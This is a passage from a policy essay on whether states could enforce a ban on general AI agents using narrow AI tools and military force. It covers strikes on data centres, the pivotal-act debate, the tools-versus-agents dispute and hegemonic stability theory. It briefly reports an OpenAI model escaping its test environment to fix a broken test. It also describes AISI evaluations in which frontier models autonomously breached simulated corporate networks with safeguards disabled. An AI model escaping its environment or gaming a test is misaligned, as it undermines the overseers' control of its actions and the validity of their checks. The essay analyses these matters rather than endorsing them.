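A large data centre is an easier target than a buried enrichment plant because it sits above ground, depends on an outside power supply and is full of fragile equipment. Narrow AI can help planners choose targets, plan routes around air defences and coordinate drones, but the enforcer still needs aircraft, munitions, bases and pilots or operators. Some states could already destroy a data centre from the air without better AI. Better AI would give them more precision, fewer losses and perhaps more confidence that they had the right building.

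It is harder to judge how long a strike would delay the violator. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities in peace and war. They found that some had delayed the target, both by destroying facilities and by making foreign suppliers more reluctant, but doubted that the conditions behind the clearest successes would often recur. The effect on suppliers is more encouraging for an enforcer, because advanced chips come from even fewer sources than reactors did.

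Iran is the most recent and least reassuring case. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, but as of November 2026 had still not let inspectors in.

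Donald Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Eight months after the strikes, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Trump has long said the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war hit nuclear facilities again. The heaviest fighting ended in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear work.

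The attacks destroyed buildings that inspectors knew about, but they also ended the inspections, so nobody outside Iran can say how long the bombing delayed its nuclear program. Before June 2025, IAEA staff visited Iranian facilities almost daily. As of November 2026, they could not verify the location or condition of the most important material, Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Business Times reports that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material were unknown.

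An AI project would be even harder to keep track of after a strike. The equivalent of the uranium is the trained model, which fits on a portable drive, and the violator can copy it any number of times. A strike after training would destroy the chips but not the model. It could limit how many copies the violator could run and prevent the next training run. To prevent a general agent from existing, an enforcer would have to strike during training, when it would have the least evidence about what the project was.

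Iran's reaction also shows how force can undermine detection. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. It has since argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. A government asked to admit AI inspectors would know this history. Most effective ways to find violations need the host's consent, and a few well-publicised strikes could make that consent much harder to get.

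*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead cites the 2025 strike on Iran as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty, claiming that "This method has worked before." It adds that the world has gone eighty years without a large nuclear war, and that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. The strike is a fair precedent for states' willingness to use force, leaving aside whether that force is legal, but it is weak evidence that force works, because the same states attacked again within a year and the fate of the uranium remains uncertain.

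Deterrence might matter more than the strikes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, and that one that did not understand it would hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom together. They accept that some state might gamble if it believed that AI offered a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They would have the coalition make its threat clear beforehand and, if a state went ahead anyway, carry it out even at the risk of war. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, puts force at the end of a longer series of measures.

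Both plans put the main nuclear powers on the enforcing side, so the plans are much less useful if one of those powers is the violator.

### Defences against retaliation

An enforcer that could block a nuclear counter-attack would have more freedom to use force against a nuclear state. Narrow AI could help detect launches, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign interceptors. But the enforcer would also need enough interceptors, and a defence against nuclear weapons has to be close to perfect.

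Suppose the violator launches 100 warheads, and the defence stops each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is 37%, and on average one gets through. If the probability is 95%, the chance of stopping them all is below 1%, and five get through on average. Independence is a generous assumption, because a flaw in the tracking software could let many through at once. The violator can also build more warheads, or deliver one by aircraft, ship or lorry.

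The enforcer could use narrow tools to find and destroy missile launchers and submarines before they fire, instead of intercepting warheads. This might work against a small arsenal. It would also give the threatened state a reason to launch before it lost its weapons, and the state would have that reason as soon as it learned that the enforcer's tracking had improved.

A defence reliable enough to remove the fear of retaliation would let the enforcer attack any country without being attacked in return. That goes well beyond superiority in narrow tools and is close to a decisive strategic advantage, so defending premise 6 would then require explaining how anyone could restrain the enforcer. Without such a defence, a nuclear-armed great power can refuse to stop, and the enforcer can only deny it chips, bargain with it and try sabotage too limited to start a war.

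### The dispute over pivotal acts

These limits apply to a state with armies and allies. The debate about pivotal acts began with an actor in a weaker position, an AI laboratory trying to stop its competitors. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that the first group to build AGI will have little time, because within about two years five others will also be able to destroy the world. The first group must therefore prevent the others from building an AGI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky's example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed.

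Yudkowsky then claims that an AI weak enough to be safe could not carry out a pivotal act. If it could, he reasons, people could probably do it now without the AI. They cannot, because their opponents are roughly as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. They would need a system that can solve problems they cannot, and that ability would make it dangerous. Building a harmless weak AI does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He also thinks the AI would have to succeed without much practice, because people would notice repeated failed attempts at something like burning every GPU.

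If Yudkowsky is right, premise 3 looks hopeless, since narrow tools are weak systems in his sense, but his argument depends on the opponents being roughly equal. That condition holds for his recurring example, a laboratory facing Facebook's AI researchers, but not for the United States facing a small country. The United States controls much of the chip supply and has an air force, so it could stop many projects now, even without narrow AI. An enforcer can also raid again if its first raid misses, provided that the violator has not finished.

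Yudkowsky can consistently hold both that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act and that states could enforce a ban by force, because enforcement relies on the states' power, with AI at most an aid. His claim about weak AI counts most against premise 3 when the violator is a great power, since the two sides are then closer to equal and a better satellite classifier will not decide the outcome.

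The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made another argument against pivotal acts, also in 2022. He argued that a laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals does harm long before it can act. Outsiders stop trusting it and working with it, and its own staff begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rival laboratories hear about the plan from people who leave, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and speed up their own work. Once the laboratory has the power to act, it feels pressure to use that power quickly.

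Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if a safe AGI project leaves all others running, an unsafe one will probably follow. But he argues that the first project need not stop the others itself, because it could show its results to influential outsiders, who could then persuade governments to regulate. He even supports developing weapons that destroy computer hardware without hurting people, for use against an AI that has escaped or a country that is building AGI recklessly. But he objects to AI laboratories being the ones to plan for this.

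This leaves room for a government as enforcer, and Critch's emergency weapons resemble the enforcer's tools. But his point about fear still applies to governments. A state that announces it will destroy other countries' data centres gives them a reason to bury the data centres, disperse them and finish sooner. Clear published rules may reduce the harm, since a country can avoid attack by obeying them. The laboratories in Critch's example cannot do this, because the plan is to shut them down whatever they do.

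Critics of Critch doubt that demonstrations would move governments. One pointed out that frightening results have not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though a plague is easier to understand than a misaligned AI and less money is at stake. The same critic thought a single actor was far more likely to succeed than a group of governments, even after allowing for the hostility its plans would provoke.

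Another participant predicted that after the chips burned, every government would regard the group responsible as an enemy, attack it and rebuild the factories in a more hostile atmosphere. To make the destruction permanent, the group would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and would probably have to become a world government or control the existing ones. The participant argued that anyone who could safely build that AI would already have solved most of the alignment problem. One reply suggested tiny machines that would keep destroying GPUs indefinitely, though not as a realistic plan. The objector expected people to design chips that the machines would not recognise.

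Yudkowsky raised a similar question about gentler proposals, such as an "immune system" for the internet, in which a worldwide network of devices would disable any equipment found running rogue AI. He asked who would operate the network, how it would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he chose the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is.

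An enforcer of a ban accepts a version of the day-after problem in advance. It expects to keep inspecting and, if necessary, attacking, rather than to end the danger with one act. Whether that counts as success depends on what the delay is meant to achieve. A contributor to the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* argued that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, losing all chip factories for a decade would give people 5 to 20 times as long to make AI safe. The contributor was replying to a post that doubted the world would be in a better position when the decade ended. An enforcer that only delays violators may be good enough for someone who expects safety researchers to use the time well, but anyone who wants the ban to last indefinitely needs every delay to be followed by another.

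### Do tools lose to agents?

So far the enforcer's narrow tools have mostly assisted ordinary forms of power. They would have to do more in cyber operations, where the software itself finds and exploits weaknesses. Whether a narrow tool can outperform a general agent at this is part of an older disagreement about tools and agents.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers the proposal to limit AI to classification and prediction, with people approving and carrying out every action. Gwern argues that such tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn. A system that can try things, see the results and decide what to look at next gets better information than one that waits for a person. If this is right, the enforcer of the ban would have to use a kind of AI inferior to the one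 violators may be using.

The strongest alternative comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each perform some task, and together they can do as much as a general intelligence. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, Drexler describes agents as a class of products and denies that they are a "natural or necessary engine of progress". A later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, includes AI research among the services.

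Drexler's model suits an enforcer well. One service reads satellite images, another compares shipping records, a third looks for flaws in software, and officers decide what to do with the results. But war makes it harder to keep the services within these limits. McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, calls military AI an especially risky case, since military goals are harder to specify than financial ones and there is a strong incentive to get ahead of the competition. The bundle can also become a general agent of the kind the ban forbids. If another service decides which of the others to use and in what order, without waiting for an officer, the bundle pursues goals across many kinds of task, which makes it a general agent by any reasonable reading.

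The 2026 cyber results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, offer a partial test. AISI has models try to take over simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take people 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

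AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, the type of equipment Stuxnet attacked. AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the published results.

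| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

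The run counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run.

All of these are general-purpose language models. On Zero Energy, AISI gave them only an objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, built or repaired their own tools and combined what they had learned from several systems and fields. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This resembles what Gwern predicted agents would be good at, and it is hard to see how a program that only recognises known weaknesses could do the same.

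The comparison is weaker evidence about specialised systems, because AISI's published results for The Last Ones cover only language models. The most specialised of these are OpenAI's Codex models, which are general models with extra training in programming. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex both fell short of Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps, but both are older than Mythos Preview. A system built only for network intrusion by an intelligence agency with a large budget might do better than any of these models, and the agency would be unlikely to publish the score. The best public results come from general models, and nobody has shown in these tests that a narrow system can match them.

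A specialist would also have to keep improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI warns that it has few long tasks to measure with, and the estimate rests on a small number of models.

The results also don't show that any AI could shut down a defended project. AISI's two earlier ranges had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no login details. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought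 it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks unaided. A government hiding a general-agent project would presumably be more careful about security than an average business.

Yudkowsky's list gives another reason to expect generality. He compares restricting an AI to useful abilities with building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, since a method that solves one problem also solves the other. Training an AI to investigate an unfamiliar network may likewise produce one that can investigate many kinds of unfamiliar problems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the related claim that AIs trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. One incident cannot establish a tendency, but the cyber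 results also suggest one.

Defenders of tools reply that most of a language model's ability comes from training it to predict a fixed body of data, which does not make it an agent, and that a small added program makes it act on its own. If so, an enforcer could keep the lawful model and replace the program with a human operator.

Speed is the obstacle to having a person supervise every step. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Much of that is probably the same material read repeatedly. But even if only 1% were new text that a supervisor had to read, she would need about 37 hours at 250 words a minute, more than twice as long as the run. She could finish much sooner by approving only the important actions, but the model would then choose its own steps between approvals.

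### The enforcer's exemption

If narrow tools are good enough, the enforcer can obey its own ban. This seems plausible for chip tracking, satellite analysis and air strikes, because the tools assist people and the enforcement itself relies on ordinary force. For cyber operations, the 2026 results suggest that an enforcer limited to narrow tools would be giving up the most capable systems available, so it would have to either accept that disadvantage or exempt itself from the ban.

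An enforcer's restriction to narrow tools is easiest to accept while a violator's project has not yet succeeded. Once the violator has a working general agent, it can use the agent to defend its networks, look for the enforcer's sensors and attack the enforcer's tools. The enforcer would then face a better-equipped opponent, and the gap would be widest in the case the ban is meant to prevent. The enforcer would have to rely on detecting the project before it succeeds or on bombing it.

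An enforcer that exempts itself from the ban conflicts with premise 1, because the ban is worth enforcing only if general agents are too dangerous to allow. If nobody can control a general agent, the enforcer's is as dangerous as the violator's. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor that melts down unless people actively maintain it. If the enforcer can control its agent, other governments will ask why they may not build agents that meet the same standard. Tegmark would let them, since he counts a provably controllable general system as a tool. His definition would resolve the hypocrisy, but the enforcer would lose its monopoly on general agents.

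The enforcer might reply that it can be trusted with this power and others cannot, but a rival government has no reason to accept that. The rival would see a state that had kept a decisive technology for itself and forbidden it to everyone else.

A narrower exemption, limited to models that existed when the ban began, may be easier to defend. The enforcer could stop all new training and use these models only in cyber operations against confirmed violations. Since the ban forbids developing general agents, some governments might agree that running an old one under supervision breaks no rule. They would still have to accept the enforcer connecting the model to the tools that make it an agent, which it would punish a developer for doing with a downloaded model.

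A frozen stock of models would not stay exclusive for long either. The National Cyber Security Centre, drawing on AISI's reporting, says that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and expects them to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. If the ban came into force after that, the enforcer's old models would be no better than what a violator already had. Under an earlier ban, the enforcer would have its advantage only because it had built the most capable general models while that was still lawful.

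## Why would a dominant state police the ban, and why would others comply?

Even if the enforcer's tools can stop a violator, someone has to pay for the searches, the diplomacy and the occasional raid. Premise 4 is that the state with the best narrow tools would bear this cost and that other states would comply. Hegemonic stability theory is the main attempt to explain why one powerful state might do this, though it was developed to explain trade and monetary relations.

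### Two versions of the theory

In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression that began in 1929 was so deep and so long because the world economy lacked a leader. He thought it needed a country that would keep its market open to goods nobody else wanted, go on lending abroad during a slump, and supply cash in a financial crisis. Britain had done this before 1914. Between the wars, according to Eichengreen and DeLong in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, Britain no longer could, and the United States could have but did not yet see that it had to. In Kindleberger's account, the leader pays for stability that benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing.

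The political scientist Robert Gilpin described a less generous leader in 1981, a dominant state that writes rules to suit itself and collects revenue in return for providing security and protecting property. Britain and the United States kept world markets open because they profited from doing so. Other states went along partly because they gained too, and partly because the dominant state could force them to. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes the "benevolent" and "coercive" strands of the theory and warns that they have different implications. A state enforcing the ban would bear the cost itself in Kindleberger's account but charge other countries for part of it in Gilpin's.

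Gilpin also explained why a dominant state seldom has to fight. Weaker states give way to a power with a reputation for strength, which he called prestige. A state earns prestige mostly by using force successfully, above all by winning wars. An enforcer whose advantage lies in software would have trouble showing its strength. Rivals cannot see how well a program reads satellite images the way they can count aircraft carriers, and a cyber weapon loses much of its value once its owner reveals how it works. The enforcer might have to expose several covert projects, or attack one, before other governments believed in its lead.

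### When one state pays for everyone

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson worked out when a single member of a group will pay for something that benefits the whole group. Safety from a dangerous general agent is a public good, meaning a state enjoys it whether or not it helps pay. Let V be the ban's value to all states together, s one state's share of that value, and C the total cost of enforcement. That state will enforce the ban alone if sV > C, or equivalently if s > C/V.

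Suppose the ban is worth 100 in total and costs 30 to enforce. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 40, pays 30 and is 10 better off, so it enforces the ban even though the other states gain 60 without paying. A state that receives 25% would lose 5 by enforcing the ban, so if no other state has a larger share, no state acts alone.

Snidal objects that hegemonic stability theory requires a dominant state only if countries cannot act collectively, an assumption he thinks probably fails. Suppose policing the ban costs 30 and yields benefits worth 100. A state that receives 25% of the benefits would lose 5 by policing the ban alone, but two such states could split the cost and each be 10 better off.

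In the example, neither partner gains by dropping out, because it would save 15 but lose the 25 the ban is worth to it. The difficulty is getting started, since a state that contributes its half while the other holds back loses 15 and gets nothing. Free riding returns when there are more possible partners. If five states had 20% each, any two could cover the cost, and each of the five would rather leave it to the others.

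Snidal goes further and concludes that a dominant state's decline can leave the world better off. In the same example, suppose more thorough enforcement would cost another 30 and add 60 to the ban's value. The 40% state would gain only 24 from the extra enforcement, so it stops at the basic version, and the world's net benefit is 70. Now suppose its share falls to 28% while a rival's rises to 28%. Neither would enforce the ban alone, but together they would gain 33.6 from the extra enforcement, which is enough to justify its cost. The world's net benefit rises to 100.

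Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but called his defence of the claim ill-founded and offered a different model. A later game-theoretic paper, *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, also finds that several leaders can supply a public good jointly, and identifies conditions in which followers stop free riding and contribute.

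The enforcer has costs beyond inspectors and aircraft. The table takes the example where the ban is worth 100 and changes one factor at a time.

| Situation | Gain to the enforcer | Cost to the enforcer | Does it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% share; better tools cut the cost of enforcement to 20 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| 25% share; it makes other states contribute 10 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| 40% share; it gives up general agents worth 15 to it | 40 | 45 | No |
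| 40% share; a 10% risk of retaliation that would cost it 200 | 40 | 50 | No |

Narrow tools could help premise 4 most by making enforcement cheaper. Better software might make policing the ban worthwhile for a country too small to do it with human analysts and conventional forces. But a state that leads in narrow AI, most obviously the United States, will probably lead in general AI as well, because both depend on the same chips and engineers. It would therefore give up more than any other state by obeying the ban, even before it spent anything on enforcement.

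The calculation depends even more on how dangerous governments think general agents are. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone would value the ban at far more than 100. If the ban were worth 10,000 and still cost 30, a country with a 1% share would gain 100, and dozens of governments would have a motive to enforce it alone. A dominant state would then matter only because the others lacked the means to enforce the ban. If governments thought the danger slight, even the state with the largest share would gain too little to enforce it. Persuading several governments of the danger might therefore do more to bring about enforcement than increasing one government's lead.

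### Safety is shared, but the gains from cheating are private

A country that contributes nothing to an open trading system does it little harm, and a country that spends nothing on enforcing the ban is also harmless unless it builds a general agent. If it does, it may destroy the safety that other countries' enforcement provides. Economists call such safety a weakest-link good, because the least reliable participant determines how much of it there is. So although Kindleberger's leader could tolerate many free riders, the enforcer might not be able to tolerate a single violator.

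Suppose a state receives 5% of the ban's benefits, worth 5 to it. It expects a general agent to bring it 10 in profit and military strength, and believes that building one would halve the ban's value for everyone. It would gain 10 and lose 2.5, leaving it 7.5 better off if nobody punished it. To deter it, the enforcer needs an expected penalty above 7.5, which means a penalty above about 8.3 if the chance of detection is 90%, or above 15 if it is 50%. Superior narrow tools would help by making detection more likely, which would let the enforcer rely on milder threats.

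The enforcer could also pay for compliance. The state with a 40% share has 10 left after paying for enforcement, so it could give 7.5 to one such country but not to two. Payments also encourage other governments to threaten to build general agents. Threats of force cost less as long as they work, since the enforcer need not carry them out, but the evidence in the previous section suggests that they would be least credible against nuclear-armed states.

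Olson's remedy for free riding was the selective incentive, a benefit that only contributors receive. Narrow AI tools could provide such benefits. The enforcer cannot withhold the safety that the ban provides from a country that refuses to help, but it could withhold drug-discovery software, protection against cyber attacks or satellite warnings of an invasion. This resembles Amodei's plan to share the benefits of AI with supporters. Such incentives might work well for a small country with no AI industry. A great power could build its own tools, and would be wary of depending on a rival for cyber defence.

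Rivals have a further reason to resist. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) contrasts two versions of the theory. In Kindleberger's, all countries want stability but struggle to provide it. In the version Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed, countries also care who gains more, so a state may refuse an arrangement that would make it richer if it would benefit a dangerous rival more.

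The ban could fail this test even if it made everyone safer. It would prohibit general agents, which a rival might use to overtake the enforcer, while allowing the narrow tools in which the enforcer leads. China might believe that general agents are dangerous and still see the ban as a way to preserve American superiority. Its government would have to weigh the danger from AI against the danger from the United States, and better American software would not ease its fears about American power.

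Webb and Krasner found this concern about relative gains in the Cold War record. The United States opened its markets to its military allies in Western Europe and Japan, and tolerated their departures from free trade to keep them in its camp. It restricted exports to the Soviet bloc even though this hurt American firms. The order that hegemonic stability theory explains best was therefore one among allies, whereas the most important potential violator of a ban enforced by the United States would be its main adversary.

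### Does a lead in one field carry over to others?

Theorists of hegemony describe states that lead in many areas. Webb and Krasner compare the size of economies, income per head, trade, investment and monetary reserves, and also consider oil and nuclear weapons. Gilpin quotes the economist Trout Rader's view that an empire must have some economic basis, because an advantage in military technology alone would soon pass. The proposal relies on the enforcer's lead in one kind of technology to produce obedience on trade, research and military policy.

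Political scientists call power fungible if a state can use strength in one field to get its way in another, much as money can buy different things. David Baldwin argued in 1979 that power is much less fungible than money. What counts as a resource depends on whom a state is trying to influence and what it wants them to do. Bombers that can destroy a city may be useless for freeing a captured ship's crew. On Baldwin's view, whether a better satellite classifier gives the enforcer power depends on which government it is trying to influence and what it demands.

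Robert Art argued in 1996 that military force is more fungible than this suggests. It can have side effects outside military affairs, as when protection from invasion gives allies the confidence to trade with one another. A government can also link issues deliberately, for example by offering protection in return for economic concessions. Baldwin replied in 1999 that Art had underestimated how much the results depend on the situation.

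Webb and Krasner's history supports both men. They argue that the American alliance system encouraged trade and investment among its members, who worried less about one another's growth because they were on the same side. This is the kind of side effect Art describes. But American protection did not bring full cooperation on export controls. Western European and Japanese firms faced looser limits on trade with the Soviet bloc than their American competitors did, which caused considerable tension.

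Oil supports Baldwin's argument more clearly. Arab exporters tried to cut off supplies after the Middle East war of 1967 and failed, because the United States had spare production to replace them. The same tactic worked in 1973, after the United States had become a net importer of crude oil. The United States was still the strongest military power in the West, but its military strength could not replace the missing oil.

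Similarly, if China learned to make enough of its own chips, the United States, as the enforcer, would lose the leverage of its export controls, even if its narrow AI tools were still the best in the world.

A lead in AI may not convert fully into military power. Leaving nuclear weapons aside, Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that military strength in an age of AI and drones depends on four things: drone manufacturing, AI capability and infrastructure, battlefield data to train on, and the ability to organise and deploy these despite resistance from entrenched interests. He considers American AI the best in the world but thinks the United States lost its war with Iran because its forces relied on a small number of expensive crewed weapons. A Pentagon plan of December 2025 called for 300,000 drones by 2027. Ferguson estimates that Ukraine produces 10,000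 to 20,000 a day and expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million this year.

Calling that war a defeat is Ferguson's own judgement, and he thinks AI strongly favours major powers that do adapt. But his account suggests that a state would need factories and experienced units, as well as the best programs, to dominate through narrow tools. A state with all of these would be close to the general primacy the theory assumes, so the argument would depend less on narrow AI.

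### What happened when American power declined

Hegemonic stability theory led to a testable prediction. In the 1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all thought the United States had lost or was losing its dominant position, and they expected the world economy to become less stable and less open.

*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976) compared the distribution of power with the openness of trade in six periods from 1820 onwards. The theory that a dominant state promotes open trade explained three of them well. One exception was the period between the world wars, when the United States was strong enough to lead but did not. Krasner attributed such mismatches to domestic interests and institutions that outlast the conditions in which they formed.

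The prediction for the years after 1970 was less accurate. According to Webb and Krasner, the American share of output in the OECD, a group of industrial economies, fell from 57.7% in 1953 to 39.0% in 1975. But trade kept growing faster than production. In the 1970s trade grew 6.0% a year and production 4.3%, and from 1980 to 1987 the rates were 2.9% and 2.1%. Tariffs reached historic lows, and international lending expanded enormously. Some things got worse, including exchange-rate instability, oil shocks and Third World debt, and the evidence on other trade barriers was ambiguous.

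Defenders of the theory could answer that the United States was still dominant. Its share of OECD output had stopped falling and stood at 39.8% in 1986, and its economy was almost twice the size of the Soviet economy, the next largest. They could also say that habits and institutions outlast the power that created them, though Webb and Krasner noted that nobody had systematically measured the delay. Both defences make the theory hard to refute. If a country with two-fifths of output counts as a hegemon or not depending on how well the system is doing, its size predicts very little.

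Part of the theory's appeal came from its timing, since Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recounts that American scholars turned to hegemony as the main driver of change because their country's dominance seemed to be declining. The theory still usefully explains one way order can arise, but the evidence does not establish that order needs a single leader. The theory also comes from trade and finance, where a country that breaks the rules loses customers. Nobody has tested it on a rule whose violators might expect to gain military superiority.

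### Would rivals balance against the enforcer?

States that fear a dominant power can build up their own forces or form alliances against it, which political scientists call balancing. If other great powers responded this way to a lead in narrow AI, the enforcer would face growing resistance just when it needed cooperation.

Christopher Layne argued in 1993 that such resistance was inevitable. The Soviet collapse had left the United States as the only superpower, and Layne predicted that new great powers would rise to balance it between 2000 and 2010. He cited France in the late seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth, whose dominance had prompted other states to catch up.

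William Wohlforth replied in 1999 that the American lead was too large for this to happen soon. The United States was ahead in economic, military and technological power at once, so a rival would have needed an expensive and unreliable coalition to match it. Geography also helped the United States, because oceans protected it from rivals. A country such as China or Russia that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it could threaten America, and they would turn to Washington.

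This dispute reflects two traditions in realism, the school that explains world politics by the distribution of power. Kenneth Waltz thought states tend to balance against the strongest state, whereas Gilpin thought they often accept its leadership. Villa and Gaspar (2018), in *Notas sobre hegemonia, poder e guerra em Gilpin*, report Wohlforth's view that realism would have developed differently if Gilpin had received as much attention as Waltz.

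No great-power alliance like those that fought Napoleon had formed against the United States by Layne's deadline, but China has since become the kind of rival he expected. Wohlforth thought balancing was futile because the United States led in every important respect. The proposal assumes a clear lead in only one, so his argument gives little reason to think balancing against the enforcer would be futile. Software is also cheaper to copy than a navy. Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats more than against power itself, and few governments would look more threatening than one that announced it would bomb other countries' data centres.

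The AI version of this dispute began with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States must lead in AI and "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He was writing about superintelligence rather than narrow tools. A 2025 critique by a student of international relations responded to both him and Amodei. It argued that rivals might work harder to offset a larger American lead, and that even a very large lead does not let a state dictate policy. The United States was at the height of its power in the 1990s, but it could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later withdrew from Afghanistan, despite having an economy nearly 1,200 times as large, because it was never willing to commit everything it had.

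The critique's most useful point for premise 4 is that a race for dominance uses up means of influence. Leaders usually rely on trade, aid, alliances and institutions that others regard as legitimate. A government that restricts exports and favours its own industry to stay ahead in AI weakens those ties, and may be left with only military threats. The critique concedes that export controls can coexist with cooperation, and that it is uncertain what the United States should do instead.

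An enforcer that obeyed its own ban would avoid part of this criticism, because it would not be racing to build superintelligence. Other governments would have less to fear from a state with excellent satellite analysis than from one with a general agent. They would still need a way to check that it had no such agent, but the enforcer would be reluctant to let them inspect the secret laboratories where it develops cyber weapons.

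Ferguson thinks the United States and China could enforce some global peacekeeping if they were willing to cooperate, though he doubts that anyone could verify an AI treaty. In Snidal's terms, their combined share might cover the cost. In a joint arrangement, neither would have to accept the other as its superior, which removes one motive for balancing.

If the United States tried to police the ban alone, China could lawfully balance against it by building better satellite analysis, cyber tools and drones, and each improvement would shrink the American lead. The United States could try to stop this by restricting narrow tools as well, but it would then be defending its own superiority, and governments that had complied because they feared general agents would have less reason to keep helping.

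## Has a dominant power ever policed a worldwide ban?

Enforcing a ban is harder than keeping a market open, because the enforcer has to stop others from doing something they want to do. Powerful states have tried this a few times. Britain spent six decades suppressing the Atlantic slave trade. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it had the only atomic bombs. Since 1968 it has worked, for many years with Soviet help, to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

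| | Slave trade, 1807–1867 | Atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | Non-proliferation since 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What edge did the enforcer have? | The world's strongest navy | The only atomic bombs | Alliances, trade, nuclear technology and intelligence |
| Who authorised it? | Parliament, then treaties with one state at a time | Nobody, because the Soviet Union refused the plan | A treaty that nearly every state has joined |
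| What did it cost? | About 5,000 lives and 1.8% of national income a year | Little, because the United States enforced nothing | Defence guarantees, lost exports and quarrels with allies |
| Did the ban hold? | Poorly until 1850, then increasingly well | It never began | Mostly: nine states have the weapons |
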